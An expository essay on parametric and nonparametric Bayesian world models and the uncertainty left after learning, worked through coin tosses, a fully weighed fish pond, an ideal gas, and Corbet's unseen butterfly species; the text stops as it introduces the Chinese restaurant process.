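# Parametric and Nonparametric World Models, and the Uncertainty That Learning Leaves Behind

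## Parametric and nonparametric models, and the kinds of uncertainty that remain

A world model is a probability model that an agent uses to predict what it will observe. World models are broadly either parametric or nonparametric. A parametric model describes the world with a fixed, finite list of unknown numbers, such as the average height in a population and the spread around it. A nonparametric model has no fixed list and can add structure as observations arrive, such as another species, another group, or finer detail in a curve. With either kind, learning usually makes the agent more certain but rarely removes all uncertainty, and what remains depends as much on the model as on the world. This matters beyond statistics because Bayesianism, an influential account of rational thought, treats a mind as holding probabilities that it revises by a single rule, and it must account for any uncertainty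 that no amount of evidence can remove.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability p. An agent can watch the tosses but can't observe p directly, so p is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that the agent has to infer. It differs from the agent's own probability for heads. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Bayesian decision theory, a coin lands heads 30% of the time but a person, Mary, believes it is fair, so the chance of heads is 0.3 while Mary's probability is 0.5. A Bayesian who is unsure of p spreads probability over all the values it might have. Those probabilities concern something fairly concrete, since p corresponds to the proportion of heads in an endless run of tosses. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives this interpretation for any model of two-valued outcomes.

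The agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before taking the tosses into account, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior(p) = prior(p) × P(data | p) / P(data)

The likelihood, P(data | p), is the probability of the observed tosses if the bias were p. In *Bayesian non-parametrics and the probabilistic approach to modelling*, Ghahramani (2013) argues that the prior is as much a part of the model as the likelihood, because the model yields no forecast without a prior.

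Under a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If ten tosses then give 7 heads and 3 tails, the likelihood of that particular sequence is p⁷(1 − p)³. Averaging this over the prior gives P(data) = 1/1320, so the posterior density is 1320 p⁷(1 − p)³. This is the Beta(8, 4) distribution, whose parameters are the counts of heads and tails plus one. Its mean is 8/12, or 0.67, and its standard deviation is 0.13, compared with 0.50 and 0.29 before the first toss. Ten tosses still leave a lot of uncertainty about p, since the posterior density at p = 0.5, a fair coin, is 44% of its peak.

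To predict the next toss, the agent averages p over the posterior and gets 0.67 for heads. For k heads in n tosses, this average is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the agent sees 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior's standard deviation falls to 0.014, so the agent knows the bias well. But its best prediction for the next toss is still a 0.70 probability of heads.

### Models that can grow

The coin model is parametric because it has one unknown number, however many times the coin is tossed. Orbanz and Teh, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, define a nonparametric model by two conditions. Its parameter space has infinitely many dimensions, and it uses only a finite subset of them to explain any finite sample. The second condition makes the model usable in practice, and it leads Orbanz and Teh to gloss "infinite-dimensional" as "of finite but unbounded dimension". Bayes' rule requires the prior and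 posterior to be defined on the same space, but a model that grows with its data would seem to need a new space at every step. An infinite-dimensional space solves this problem because the model can use more dimensions as it grows without changing the space.

An example from ordinary statistics shows the difference between parametric and nonparametric models. Suppose someone wants to estimate the shape of a distribution from a sample of measurements. A parametric approach fits a single bell curve, described by a mean and a variance whether the sample holds ten measurements or ten million. The Parzen window method, which is nonparametric, centres a small bell curve on each measurement and adds the curves together. A thousand measurements therefore produce a thousand small curves, and a larger sample can reveal finer detail in the distribution.

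Ghahramani describes the same contrast in terms of information. In a parametric model, past data affect predictions only through a fixed set of parameters, so an agent who knew p exactly would gain nothing from the record of earlier tosses. A nonparametric model has no such fixed limit, so the information about the data that it uses to make predictions has to keep growing as more data arrive.

Nonparametric models have infinitely many parameters, which is why Ghahramani calls the name a bit of a misnomer. Even a neural network with a billion weights is formally parametric if the number of weights stays fixed as the training data grow. For a given body of data, though, the two kinds of model can be hard to tell apart. *Nonparametric Bayesian Methods*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, reports a result by Ishwaran and colleagues that, for 1,000 observations, a model with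 only 50 overlapping clusters does practically the same job as one with infinitely many. The lecture *An Introduction to Bayesian Nonparametric Modelling* lists "a really large parametric model" among the things people mean by a nonparametric one. The formal distinction is about what happens as the data increase without limit, so any difference in leftover uncertainty ought to show most clearly in that limit.

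### When the order of observations carries no information

A theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti suggests that the nonparametric model is closer to an agent's starting point than to an ambitious option it adopts after deciding that a simple model will not do.

To the agent, the tosses in the coin example are not independent, because a first head is evidence about p and raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. But the order of the results doesn't affect their joint probability. Heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. A sequence is called exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its probability the same. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that for de Finetti, exchangeability described the agent's information, not the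 physics of the coin.

De Finetti proved that the reasoning also runs backwards. If an agent regards an infinite sequence of heads and tails as exchangeable, then its probabilities have to match those of someone who believes in an unknown bias p and holds a prior μ over it. For any n tosses with k heads,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

The agent need never have thought about a bias. The latent variable and its prior follow from the judgement that order is irrelevant. De Finetti had this two-valued case by about 1930 and, according to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009), extended it in 1937 to sequences of arbitrary real numbers. In the general version an unknown distribution F takes the place of the single number p, and the agent's prior Q is a prior over distributions:

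P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) dQ(F)

In words: the observations behave like independent draws from one distribution that the agent does not know.

Specifying F takes one number for a coin and five for a six-sided die, since the six probabilities have to add up to one. For weights in grams, or for species when nobody has a complete list of them, no finite list of numbers can specify an arbitrary distribution, so the prior Q ranges over an infinite-dimensional space unless something restricts it. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) calls a model parametric if Q puts all its probability on a family that finitely many numbers can index, such as the bell curves, and nonparametric otherwise. Someone who thinks that the order of the weights is irrelevant therefore already has a nonparametric model, unless they make the additional assumption that the weights follow a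 bell curve or another finite-parameter shape.

An agent that declines to assume a shape is still making assumptions, because it needs some particular Q, and two people who agree that order is irrelevant can hold very different ones. The theorem also requires a sequence that could go on forever; *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that it fails in general for finite ones. For example, someone who draws both balls from an urn containing one red and one black gives probability 1/2 to red then black and 1/2 to black then red, which is exchangeable. But no mixture of biases reproduces those probabilities, since ruling out two reds would require a bias of 0 towards red and ruling out two blacks would require a bias of 1. Positing a latent bias therefore involves treating the agent's observations as the start of a sequence that could continue.

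### Four kinds of leftover uncertainty

Leftover uncertainty is the uncertainty remaining in the posterior after a specified set of observations. We can divide it into four kinds, which more data affect differently.

*Noise* is uncertainty about the next observation that remains even when the agent knows every latent variable. Someone who knew for certain that p = 0.7 still could not be sure of the next toss. Whether something counts as noise depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is predictable with enough microscopic detail and random only for a model that leaves that detail out.

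*Latent spread* is the width of the posterior over a latent variable. After the ten tosses it was 0.13. Suppose somebody now melts the coin down. The agent has seen every toss the coin will ever make, but the posterior is still Beta(8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.13. Latent spread can therefore persist after an agent has measured everything there is to measure. People disagree about whether it is then uncertainty about anything real.

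*Unseen structure* consists of parts that the model allows for but that the agent has seen no instance of. A naturalist who has caught a hundred beetles of nine species may use a model that allows for a tenth species and an eleventh. The probability that the next beetle belongs to a new species is called the *unseen mass*. The coin model has no unseen structure, because heads and tails are its only possible outcomes. The Dirichlet process, a standard nonparametric prior over probability distributions, always leaves some probability for a kind not yet seen.

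*Possibilities outside the model* are ways the world could be to which the model gives no probability. If a thousand tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the agent with the coin model counts 500 of each, concludes that p is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and still gives each toss an even chance. Its posterior has narrowed, but it misses a perfectly predictable sequence because exchangeability excludes any rule about order. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls this ontological uncertainty, and takes its defining mark to be that whatever lies outside the specification never widens the error bars. A nonparametric prior does not solve this by itself, since even a prior over all distributions will miss the alternation if it treats order as irrelevant.

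Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under weak conditions, the posterior is consistent, meaning that it concentrates on the truth as observations accumulate, for every truth except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. *Nonparametric Bayesian Methods* dismisses this guarantee as solipsistic, because the agent's own prior determines which truths are excepted. It gives the example of data from a bell curve with an unknown centre, and a prior that puts all its probability on a centre of 0. The posterior then stays at 0 whatever the data are. This does not violate Doob's theorem, because every other centre belongs to the excepted set. Stronger results have to assume some form of realizability, which means that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers and, in many nonparametric cases, that the prior gives enough probability to its neighbourhood.

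### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers and machine-learning researchers usually work with two categories instead of four. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is due to chance, and epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is due to ignorance. The usual explanation is that more data can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

The standard way to put numbers on them uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty under which the toss of a fair coin has one bit. For a model with latent variable θ, data D and next observation Y,

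H(Y | D) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(θ; Y | D)

where H is entropy and E is an average over the posterior. The first term on the right is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ, and it serves as the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information, is how much the agent expects that knowledge to help with predicting Y, and it serves as the epistemic part. After 7 heads in 10 tosses the total is 0.918 bits, of which 0.861 are aleatoric and 0.057 epistemic. After 700 heads in 1,000 the epistemic part is below 0.001 bits. For the coin, then, the scheme works as advertised: noise is the aleatoric term, and latent spread accounts for the epistemic one.

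The two terms fit other kinds of uncertainty less well. Uncertainty about unseen structure falls partly under each, because the naturalist does not know which further species exist, and even someone who knew how common each species was could not say whether the next beetle would be a new one. Possibilities outside the model fall under neither term, since both are averages over hypotheses in the model.

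Critics have also found problems within the two categories. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) repeats an older objection from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the split makes sense only relative to a chosen model, as the die example showed. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), goes further and collects definitions that contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed p down to exactly two values, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it measures how far the surviving hypotheses disagree, because one predicts heads for certain and the other tails, but it is close to its minimum if it measures how many hypotheses survive. Similarly, when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the resulting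 error is aleatoric on one common definition, because more data will not remove it, and epistemic on another, because a better model will.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms are too few for the quantities researchers want to discuss: a model's uncertainty, how much of it further data would remove, the scatter in the data, and predictive accuracy. They also argue that the division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined only once someone has specified the loss for a wrong prediction, how the learner updates, and its policy for gathering data.

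Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, bases a proof on the last of those conditions. In his construction, a hidden fair coin flip J determines the outcome at one location, which the learner must predict. All the training data come from a second location, where the outcomes are fair coin flips independent of J. The learner therefore learns nothing about J from any amount of training data, and its uncertainty stays at one full bit. This uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, because all of it is mutual information, but not by the standard definition, because more training data does not reduce it. A single observation at the first location removes it entirely. Young concludes that the epistemic category must be split into uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce and uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce.

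The construction is extreme, but Young also considers a milder version. If a small fraction η of the training data comes from the location that matters, and the outcomes there are a slightly noisy copy of J, the uncertainty declines towards zero, but the learner needs on the order of 1/η observations before the uncertainty falls much. One could also defend the old definition by saying that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data. Young replies that this concedes his point, because reducibility then depends on which data are available, while the methods in everyday use assume more data of the same kind. The reply seems right, and it also applies to the melted coin, where further tosses would have narrowed the posterior but are no longer possible.

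Calling uncertainty "irreducible" is therefore incomplete without specifying what the agent can still observe. With unlimited tosses of the coin, the latent spread shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tosses, the noise stays, and there is no unseen structure to consider. A model that can grow may add new latent variables as fast as it learns the old ones, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Methods* warns that Bayesian methods, which are usually consistent in finite dimensions, are not automatically consistent in infinite ones. Which kind of remaining uncertainty is larger in such models than in parametric ones, and does it ever reach zero?

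## A fish pond and a box of gas: uncertainty after everything has been measured

The melted coin left its observer with latent spread because somebody destroyed the coin too early. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes the more general claim that someone who knows everything about a system can still be uncertain. This is true of some very ordinary parametric models, though it sounds contradictory when read literally. It can be true even when nobody has destroyed anything and there is nothing left to measure.

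### Weighing every fish

Suppose a pond holds 100 fish, which never grow, breed or die. An agent models their weights as independent draws from a bell curve with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, both latent variables. It takes the fish out one at a time, weighs each one, applies Bayes' rule, and puts the fish in another, empty pond. At the end it has the exact weight of every fish. The weights average 80 grams, with a standard deviation of 5 grams.

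The agent still does not know μ. To simplify the algebra, suppose it knew from the start that σ was 5 grams and had a flat prior over μ. After n fish, its posterior for μ is a bell curve centred on their average weight, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. For 100 fish that is 0.5 grams, so a 95% interval runs from about 79 to 81 grams. If σ is also unknown, the standard deviation for μ hardly changes, and the posterior for σ has a standard deviation of a little over a third of a gram.

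The agent knows the average weight of the fish in the pond exactly but is still uncertain about μ, so the two are different quantities. The centre of the agent's posterior for μ can also differ from the fish's average weight. If the agent had first looked at the pond and guessed that μ was 70 grams, give or take 10, its posterior would centre on 79.98 grams, although the fish average 80.

The formula σ/√n does not depend on the size of the pond, so the agent is still uncertain about μ after weighing the hundredth and last fish. To estimate the pond's actual average, the agent needs to predict only the weights of the fish it has not yet weighed, and its uncertainty is σ/√n multiplied by √(1 − n/N), where N is the number of fish in the pond. Survey statisticians call the corresponding factor for the variance, 1 − n/N, the finite population correction.

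| Fish weighed | Spread in the model's mean μ (grams) | Spread in the pond's actual average (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 |

Whether Wentworth's claim holds therefore depends on which latent variables the model contains, as readers of the example have pointed out. An agent that chose the pond's actual average as its latent variable would finish with no spread. The spread can also be negligible when a latent variable has only a few possible values. Suppose the fish came from one of two suppliers, whose stock averages 78 and 84 grams, and the agent initially thought the two equally likely. If the pond averaged 80 grams, the odds would be about 26 billion to one in favour of the first supplier, which is nearly certain.

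### The pond and the population behind it

The two columns of the table correspond to an old distinction in statistics. A finite population is a definite collection, such as the fish in this pond, whose average anyone could compute by measuring all of it. A superpopulation is a larger collection, usually infinite, from which the finite one is supposed to be a sample. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops a method for choosing what to sample, splits the error of an estimate accordingly. Without a scaling factor that the method needs for other purposes, the split is

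θ̂ₙ − θ = (θ̂ₙ − θ_N) + (θ_N − θ)

Here θ̂ₙ is the estimate from n fish, θ_N is the average of the whole pond, and θ is the average of the superpopulation. The first bracket is the error from weighing only some of the fish, and the second is the error from the pond being only one sample from the superpopulation. In the example their variances are 25/n × (1 − n/100) and 25/100, so the second does not depend on how many fish are weighed. After 50 fish, each variance is 0.25. After all 100, the first is zero and the second is still 0.25, whose square root is the half gram.

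Some statisticians would refuse to add the half gram. *Finite Population Sampling as n to N* (2026) begins with a finite population whose mean and variance are computed directly, so the only randomness comes from sampling part of it. The variability of the sample average then shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full population, and the paper calls this decline structural rather than inferential. That framework does not include the half gram, because after a full count no quantity is left to be uncertain about.

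The people who introduced infinite populations treated them as hypothetical. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the finite view to Neyman in 1923 and Bowley in 1926. It traces the infinite view to Fisher and, before him, to a 1908 paper by William Gosset, who wrote under the name Student. Gosset assumed a sample from an indefinitely large population and added in a footnote that this population "need not actually exist". In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo wrote of "hypothetical, infinite populations", and most of econometrics has followed him since, with survey sampling the main exception.

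*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes the infinite view as awkward when a researcher has observed every unit, or when nobody can say what larger population the sample came from. It also gives a different reason why uncertainty can remain after a full count. Suppose half the fish had received a new feed, and the agent wanted to know how much heavier the feed made the fish in this pond. It would need each fish's weight on both diets, but each fish has eaten only one of them. The paper's example is an experiment with ten people. Even if those ten are the entire population of interest, observing all their outcomes does not reveal the average effect of the treatment. So a complete record of what happened can leave real uncertainty about this pond, without any superpopulation, if the question is what would have happened otherwise. The half gram of uncertainty in μ is harder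 to interpret, because the agent has not asked what would have happened otherwise.

### What produced the fish

One candidate is the process that stocked the pond. If the fish came from a hatchery, its breeding stock, feed and water may determine a long-run average weight, μ, for the fish it produces, and measuring 100 fish does not reveal μ exactly. This uncertainty matters when the hatchery stocks a second pond. An agent that knew μ would forecast the average weight of the next 100 fish with a standard deviation of 0.5 grams, while an agent that had measured only the first pond would have a standard deviation of 0.71 grams.

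People who object to Wentworth's claim often argue that the agent never knew everything, because it knew the fish but not where they came from. If so, there is no paradox, and the spread is an example of what Young described with his two locations: no more data of the same kind is left, but data from another source, such as the hatchery's next batch, would reduce the spread.

Wentworth can answer by enlarging the system to include the hatchery and everything else. One reader suggested how μ might remain uncertain even then. If the universe ran on a short program that set a mean weight for fish and then drew the individual weights pseudo-randomly, μ would be a real feature of the world, but no observation inside the world would settle its value. An agent that considered every possible program could see all the fish there will ever be and still be unsure which number the program contains.

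Most ponds, and perhaps most universes, contain no number that corresponds to μ, the centre of the bell curve. A fish's weight depends on its age, its food and how crowded the water was, and nothing in that history has to correspond to such a centre. μ refers to something real only if the model is at least roughly true of the process that produced the weights. An agent that uses a bell curve only for convenience has the same half gram of spread, with no guarantee that the spread is about any real quantity.

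### Imagining the fish that never existed

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) offer a different account that does not need the hatchery. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, they argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations. They treat a parameter as something one would know precisely given the entire population, so uncertainty about the parameter is uncertainty about the data one has not seen.

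Their procedure, predictive resampling, starts with the agent's 100 weights and its forecast for a 101st fish, which is a bell curve centred on 80 grams with a standard deviation slightly above 5. The agent draws an imaginary weight from that forecast, adds it to the record as if it were real, and updates the forecast. It then draws fish 102 and continues for many thousands of fish. At the end, it notes the average of the whole record and starts again from the original 100. The averages differ from run to run, and their distribution is the agent's uncertainty about μ.

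The half gram comes out of this exactly. When the record grows from n to n + 1 fish, the new weight pulls the average up or down, but the expected value of the new average equals the old one. A sequence with that property is a martingale, hence the name of the paper. The step adds a variance of 25 × (1/n − 1/(n + 1)). When the steps are added together, each intermediate term cancels against the next, and a run that stops at M fish in total has a variance of

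25 × (1/100 − 1/M)

Extending the record to 200 fish gives a standard deviation of 0.35 grams, and extending it to 1,000 gives 0.47. As the number of fish grows without limit, the standard deviation approaches 0.50, the same as that of the posterior from Bayes' rule. Doob had already proved the general result that extending the data indefinitely with a Bayesian's own forecasts gives the usual posterior. *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* (2023), which applies the idea to neural networks, describes uncertainty about the parameter as equivalent to uncertainty about the unseen observations from n + 1 to infinity.

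On this account, the uncertainty left after the census depends on what counts as the entire population. *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* also defines a finite version, which stops at a chosen population size. The spread is zero if the agent stops at the 100 fish that exist, because there are no more fish to imagine, but half a gram if it treats the pond as the start of an endless series. De Finetti's theorem also needs an endless series. *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (2025) obtains the Bayesian posterior as the limit of estimates from larger and larger populations, and states that "Bayesian uncertainty arises from the unseen data."

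Fong and colleagues allow more freedom in choosing the forecasts. One could drop the bell curve and let each imaginary fish be a copy of a fish picked at random from the record so far. This is in effect the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin published in 1981, and it too gives a spread of 0.50 grams. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls such posteriors "prior-free" because nobody has to write down a prior for the parameter, and cites extensions to time series and mixture models. But somebody still has to make assumptions about how the record would continue, and when the pond has no more fish, the record cannot show that those assumptions are good.

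### A box of gas

Wentworth's preferred example is an ideal gas, which he used in a dispute with Richard Ngo over whether vague claims require degrees of truth. The model has a single latent variable, the temperature T. It treats each of the three components of a particle's velocity as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance kT/m, where m is the particle's mass and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Hotter gases have faster particles, so a wider spread of velocities is evidence of a higher T.

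Now suppose the agent records the velocity of every particle. N particles supply 3N draws, and an estimate of a variance from that many draws has a relative spread of about √(2/(3N)). For 100 particles this is 8%. For 10²² particles, roughly the number of molecules in 400 cubic centimetres of air, it is about 10⁻¹¹, or a few billionths of a kelvin at room temperature. Wentworth stipulates that these particles are the whole world, so there is nothing else to observe, and he accepts that nothing could resolve the small uncertainty that remains.

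The same number appears in physics, where its meaning is less mysterious. Prosper (1992), in *Temperature fluctuations in a heat bath*, considers two boxes of gas in thermal contact. The smaller box serves as a thermometer and the other is the heat bath. He uses Bayes' theorem to infer the bath's inverse temperature, 1/T, from the total energy of the thermometer. His prior follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle that changing the units of energy should not change the conclusions. With an infinite bath, the relative spread is 1/√n = √(2/(3N)), where n = 3N/2 and N is the number of particles in the thermometer.

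The prior matters only for very small systems. With three particles, the relative spread in T is 63% under Prosper's prior and 82% under Phillies's earlier prior, which is uniform in T. With 100 particles, the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In Prosper's calculation the spread concerns the bath, which the agent has not measured. His formula for a finite bath shows what happens as that unmeasured part gets smaller. The square of the relative spread becomes

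(1/n) × m/(m + n + 1)

where m now stands for 3/2 times the number of particles in the bath, and the quantity inferred is a temperature set by the combined energy of both boxes. A thermometer of 100 particles gives 8.2% with an infinite bath, 5.8% with a bath of another 100 particles, and 0.8% when the bath is a single particle. Apart from the added 1, the second factor is the finite population correction, and it does for the gas what it did for the last few fish.

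Wentworth's gas combines the two situations. Physics prescribes independent bell-curve velocities with a common T for particles that exchange energy with an inexhaustible bath, but his stipulation removes the bath. The mathematics is still correct, and an agent can model a closed box this way. However, T would ordinarily describe the bath, and here there is no bath for it to describe.

### Whether temperature can be uncertain

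Physicists have argued about a closely related question, whether the temperature of a small system fluctuates. The 2017 review *Temperature in and out of equilibrium* reports Charles Kittel's objection that it cannot. In the standard description of a system in contact with a bath, temperature is a fixed parameter, so only the energy varies. On this view, the spread in temperature is the uncertainty in estimating a constant from varying energies.

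*Estimate of temperature and its uncertainty in small systems* (2011) reaches the same conclusion and infers that more measurements can make the uncertainty as small as one likes. A hundred independent readings of the 100-particle thermometer would reduce the uncertainty from 8% to 0.8%, provided that the experimenter waits long enough between readings for the gas to exchange energy with the bath. Repeated readings don't help in a sealed box, because the energy never changes and the second reading repeats the first. An agent that treated the second reading as an independent sample would narrow its posterior without having learned anything.

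Statistical mechanics can also define temperature without any estimation. The entropy S of a gas is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that have a given energy E, and the temperature T depends on how fast the entropy grows with energy: 1/T = ∂S/∂E. For an ideal gas, Prosper obtains T = E/(n − 1), with temperature measured in units of energy. For 100 particles, n = 150, so T = E/149. An agent that knows all the velocities knows E, so it can calculate the temperature exactly, without a posterior distribution.

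We can choose which arrangements to count. Boltzmann's entropy counts those at energy E, while Gibbs's counts all those up to E. Zhang, Fei and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Temperature in Finite-sized System*, show that the best unbiased estimate of 1/T agrees with Boltzmann's entropy and the best unbiased estimate of T agrees with Gibbs's. For 100 particles, the Boltzmann and Gibbs temperatures are E/149 and E/150 respectively. They differ by less than 1%, and each definition gives an exact figure.

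The essay *Entropy and Temperature* treats entropy as a measure of what an observer does not know. An observer who knows every position and momentum is left with one possible arrangement, so the entropy is zero. The essay therefore defends the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a glass of hot water would be at absolute zero to someone who knew the state of every molecule. The idea is that such a person could in principle extract all of the water's heat as useful work. A commenter objected that temperature would then no longer predict which way heat flows or what a thermometer reads. The author replied that someone with perfect knowledge could calculate both from mechanics and would not need temperature.

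The same complete list of velocities has now given a temperature with an 8% spread, a temperature of exactly E/149, and a temperature of zero, depending only on the probability model. Wentworth's result is correct for the model he chose, but it does not show that the temperature of a fully measured gas is physically uncertain.

### Keeping the model after the census

For questions about these 100 fish, it seems right for the agent to discard the model. The agent has the weight of every fish, and would be uncertain only because it kept using a bell curve it no longer needed. If someone asks how many fish weigh more than 90 grams, the list of weights gives the exact number, whereas the model gives only an expected number of about two.

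People usually defend keeping the model because it is compact. Two numbers replace a hundred weights, and in the gas one number replaces 3 × 10²² velocity components that nobody could store. An imprecision of half a gram seems acceptable in exchange.

Coding theory offers one way to interpret the posterior's half-gram spread in μ. Suppose the agent uses its bell curve to write the list of weights, to the nearest gram, in as few binary digits as possible. With the curve centred on 80 grams, the list takes about 437 bits. Moving the centre by half a gram adds less than one bit to the whole list, but moving it by 5 grams adds 72. So the posterior marks out the values of μ that describe the pond about equally well. This interpretation needs neither a hatchery nor imaginary fish. But it makes the half gram a tolerance rather than uncertainty about any fact, and it doesn't explain why the agent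 should keep track of it. An agent that wanted only a short description could write down "average 80, standard deviation 5" and be certain of both figures.

The spread is useful when the agent applies its summary to something else, such as the hatchery's next delivery or the bath around the thermometer. There, μ and T help to predict future observations, and an agent that ignored the spread would be overconfident about them. If there is nothing else to apply the summary to, as Wentworth stipulates for his gas, the compact model may still be worth having because it takes little computation to use, but its remaining spread no longer affects any prediction that could turn out wrong. The spread is then "irreducible" only in a trivial sense, because no observation depends on it and so none can reduce it.

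A more serious weakness of the compact model is that it assumes the weights follow a single bell curve, and its half gram of uncertainty does not include the chance that this is wrong. Suppose that 50 of the fish weigh 75 grams and the other 50 weigh 85, perhaps because they hatched in different years. The average is still 80 and the standard deviation still 5, so the agent's posterior for μ is still 80 grams, give or take 0.5. The model predicts that about 31 of the 100 fish weigh between 78 and 82 grams, but none do. To learn that the fish form two groups, the agent would have needed a prior that gave some probability to shapes other than a single bell curve. Someone who intends to weigh every fish could instead do that first and choose a curve afterwards, as another reader of the example suggested. Strictly speaking, this is also a kind of Bayesian updating, from an earlier prior that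 the agent never wrote down.

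## Butterflies and unseen species: a model that always expects something new

An agent that has weighed all 100 fish in a pond knows it has finished, but a naturalist in a rainforest has no complete list of species and might always find another. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch if he went back for another two years. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) retells the story and notes that researchers have since faced the same question with bacteria, genetic variants and the size of an author's vocabulary.

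### Estimating a column that does not exist

Corbet had caught 620 species. Of these, 118 were represented by a single specimen, 74 by two, 44 by three, 24 by four, and so on (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943, *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*). The answer to his question depends on the species he had not caught, which no collection records.

The estimate that statisticians now usually quote comes from a 1956 paper by I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin:

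118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

It looks odd that species already in the collection should count alternately for and against new ones. To see why they do, take a species common enough that Corbet would catch λ specimens in two years on average. If he comes across them at random and at a steady rate, he catches exactly i specimens with probability e^(−λ) λⁱ/i!. The species is a discovery on the second trip if he misses it on the first and then catches it, which has probability

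e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ)λ − e^(−λ)λ²/2! + e^(−λ)λ³/3! − …

The terms on the right are the probabilities of catching that species exactly once, twice, three times and so on during the first trip. Summing over every species in the forest shows that the expected number of discoveries is the expected number of species caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on with alternating signs. Corbet can estimate each of these from his counts without knowing λ for any species or how many species the forest contains.

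The sum above stops at species caught 15 times. If we use the counts from 1943 to extend it to species caught 24 times, the running total swings between 66 and 80 and ends at 75 again. For a long time nobody had a principled error bar for such estimates, but *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) provides one. For a return trip as long as the first, the variance of the error is roughly the number of species already seen plus the estimate. Here that is 620 + 75 = 695, which gives a standard deviation of about 26 and a 95% interval from about 23 to 127 new species.

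Fisher's own method was to assume a shape for the abundances. In his series the expected number of species with i specimens is αxⁱ/i, where x is slightly less than 1 and α measures how rich the fauna is. The number of species in a catch of N specimens is then

S = α ln(1 + N/α)

For Corbet's butterflies α is about 135, and doubling a large catch adds α ln 2, or about 94 species. The gap between 94 and 75 arises partly because the series doesn't fit the data exactly. It predicts 135 species with a single specimen, but Corbet had 118.

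### The chance that the next butterfly is new

A simpler question is how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species. A good estimate of this probability, called the unseen mass, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

The reasoning needs only the assumption that order carries no information. Any of the n butterflies could then equally well have been the last one caught. Pick one at random and pretend that it was. It would have been a new species, compared with the other n − 1, exactly when it is the only specimen of its kind. So the proportion of such butterflies estimates the chance of a discovery at the nth catch. If p stands for the frequency of a species, the two expectations are

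E[species seen once / n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

E[unseen mass after n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

These differ by one factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for any species rare enough to have escaped notice.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1991), Alan Turing noticed during his wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park that the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on carries information about probabilities. Good, his statistical assistant, published the method in 1953 and stressed that it hardly depends on how the population frequencies are distributed (Good, 1953).

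The R help page for the *corbet* dataset gives a total catch of 9,031 butterflies, so the estimated unseen mass is 118/9,031, or 1.3%, about one butterfly in 77. This is probably an overestimate, because Corbet stopped collecting every specimen he saw of a species once he had 24, which leaves the common species under-represented in the total. A bound by the statistician Herbert Robbins, cited in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), puts the estimate's mean squared error at no more than 1/n, whatever the species frequencies are. For 9,031 butterflies, that allows a typical error of one percentage point in the worst case, nearly as large as the estimate itself, though real collections are seldom the worst case.

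### Restaurants with unlimited tables

Good–Turing estimates a single number, but a Bayesian agent needs a prior over all possible species frequencies. The standard nonparametric choice is the Dirichlet process, whose positive parameter a controls how readily the agent expects new species. Averaging over the unknown frequencies, as the coin's observer averaged over p, gives a prediction rule called the Chinese restaurant process.

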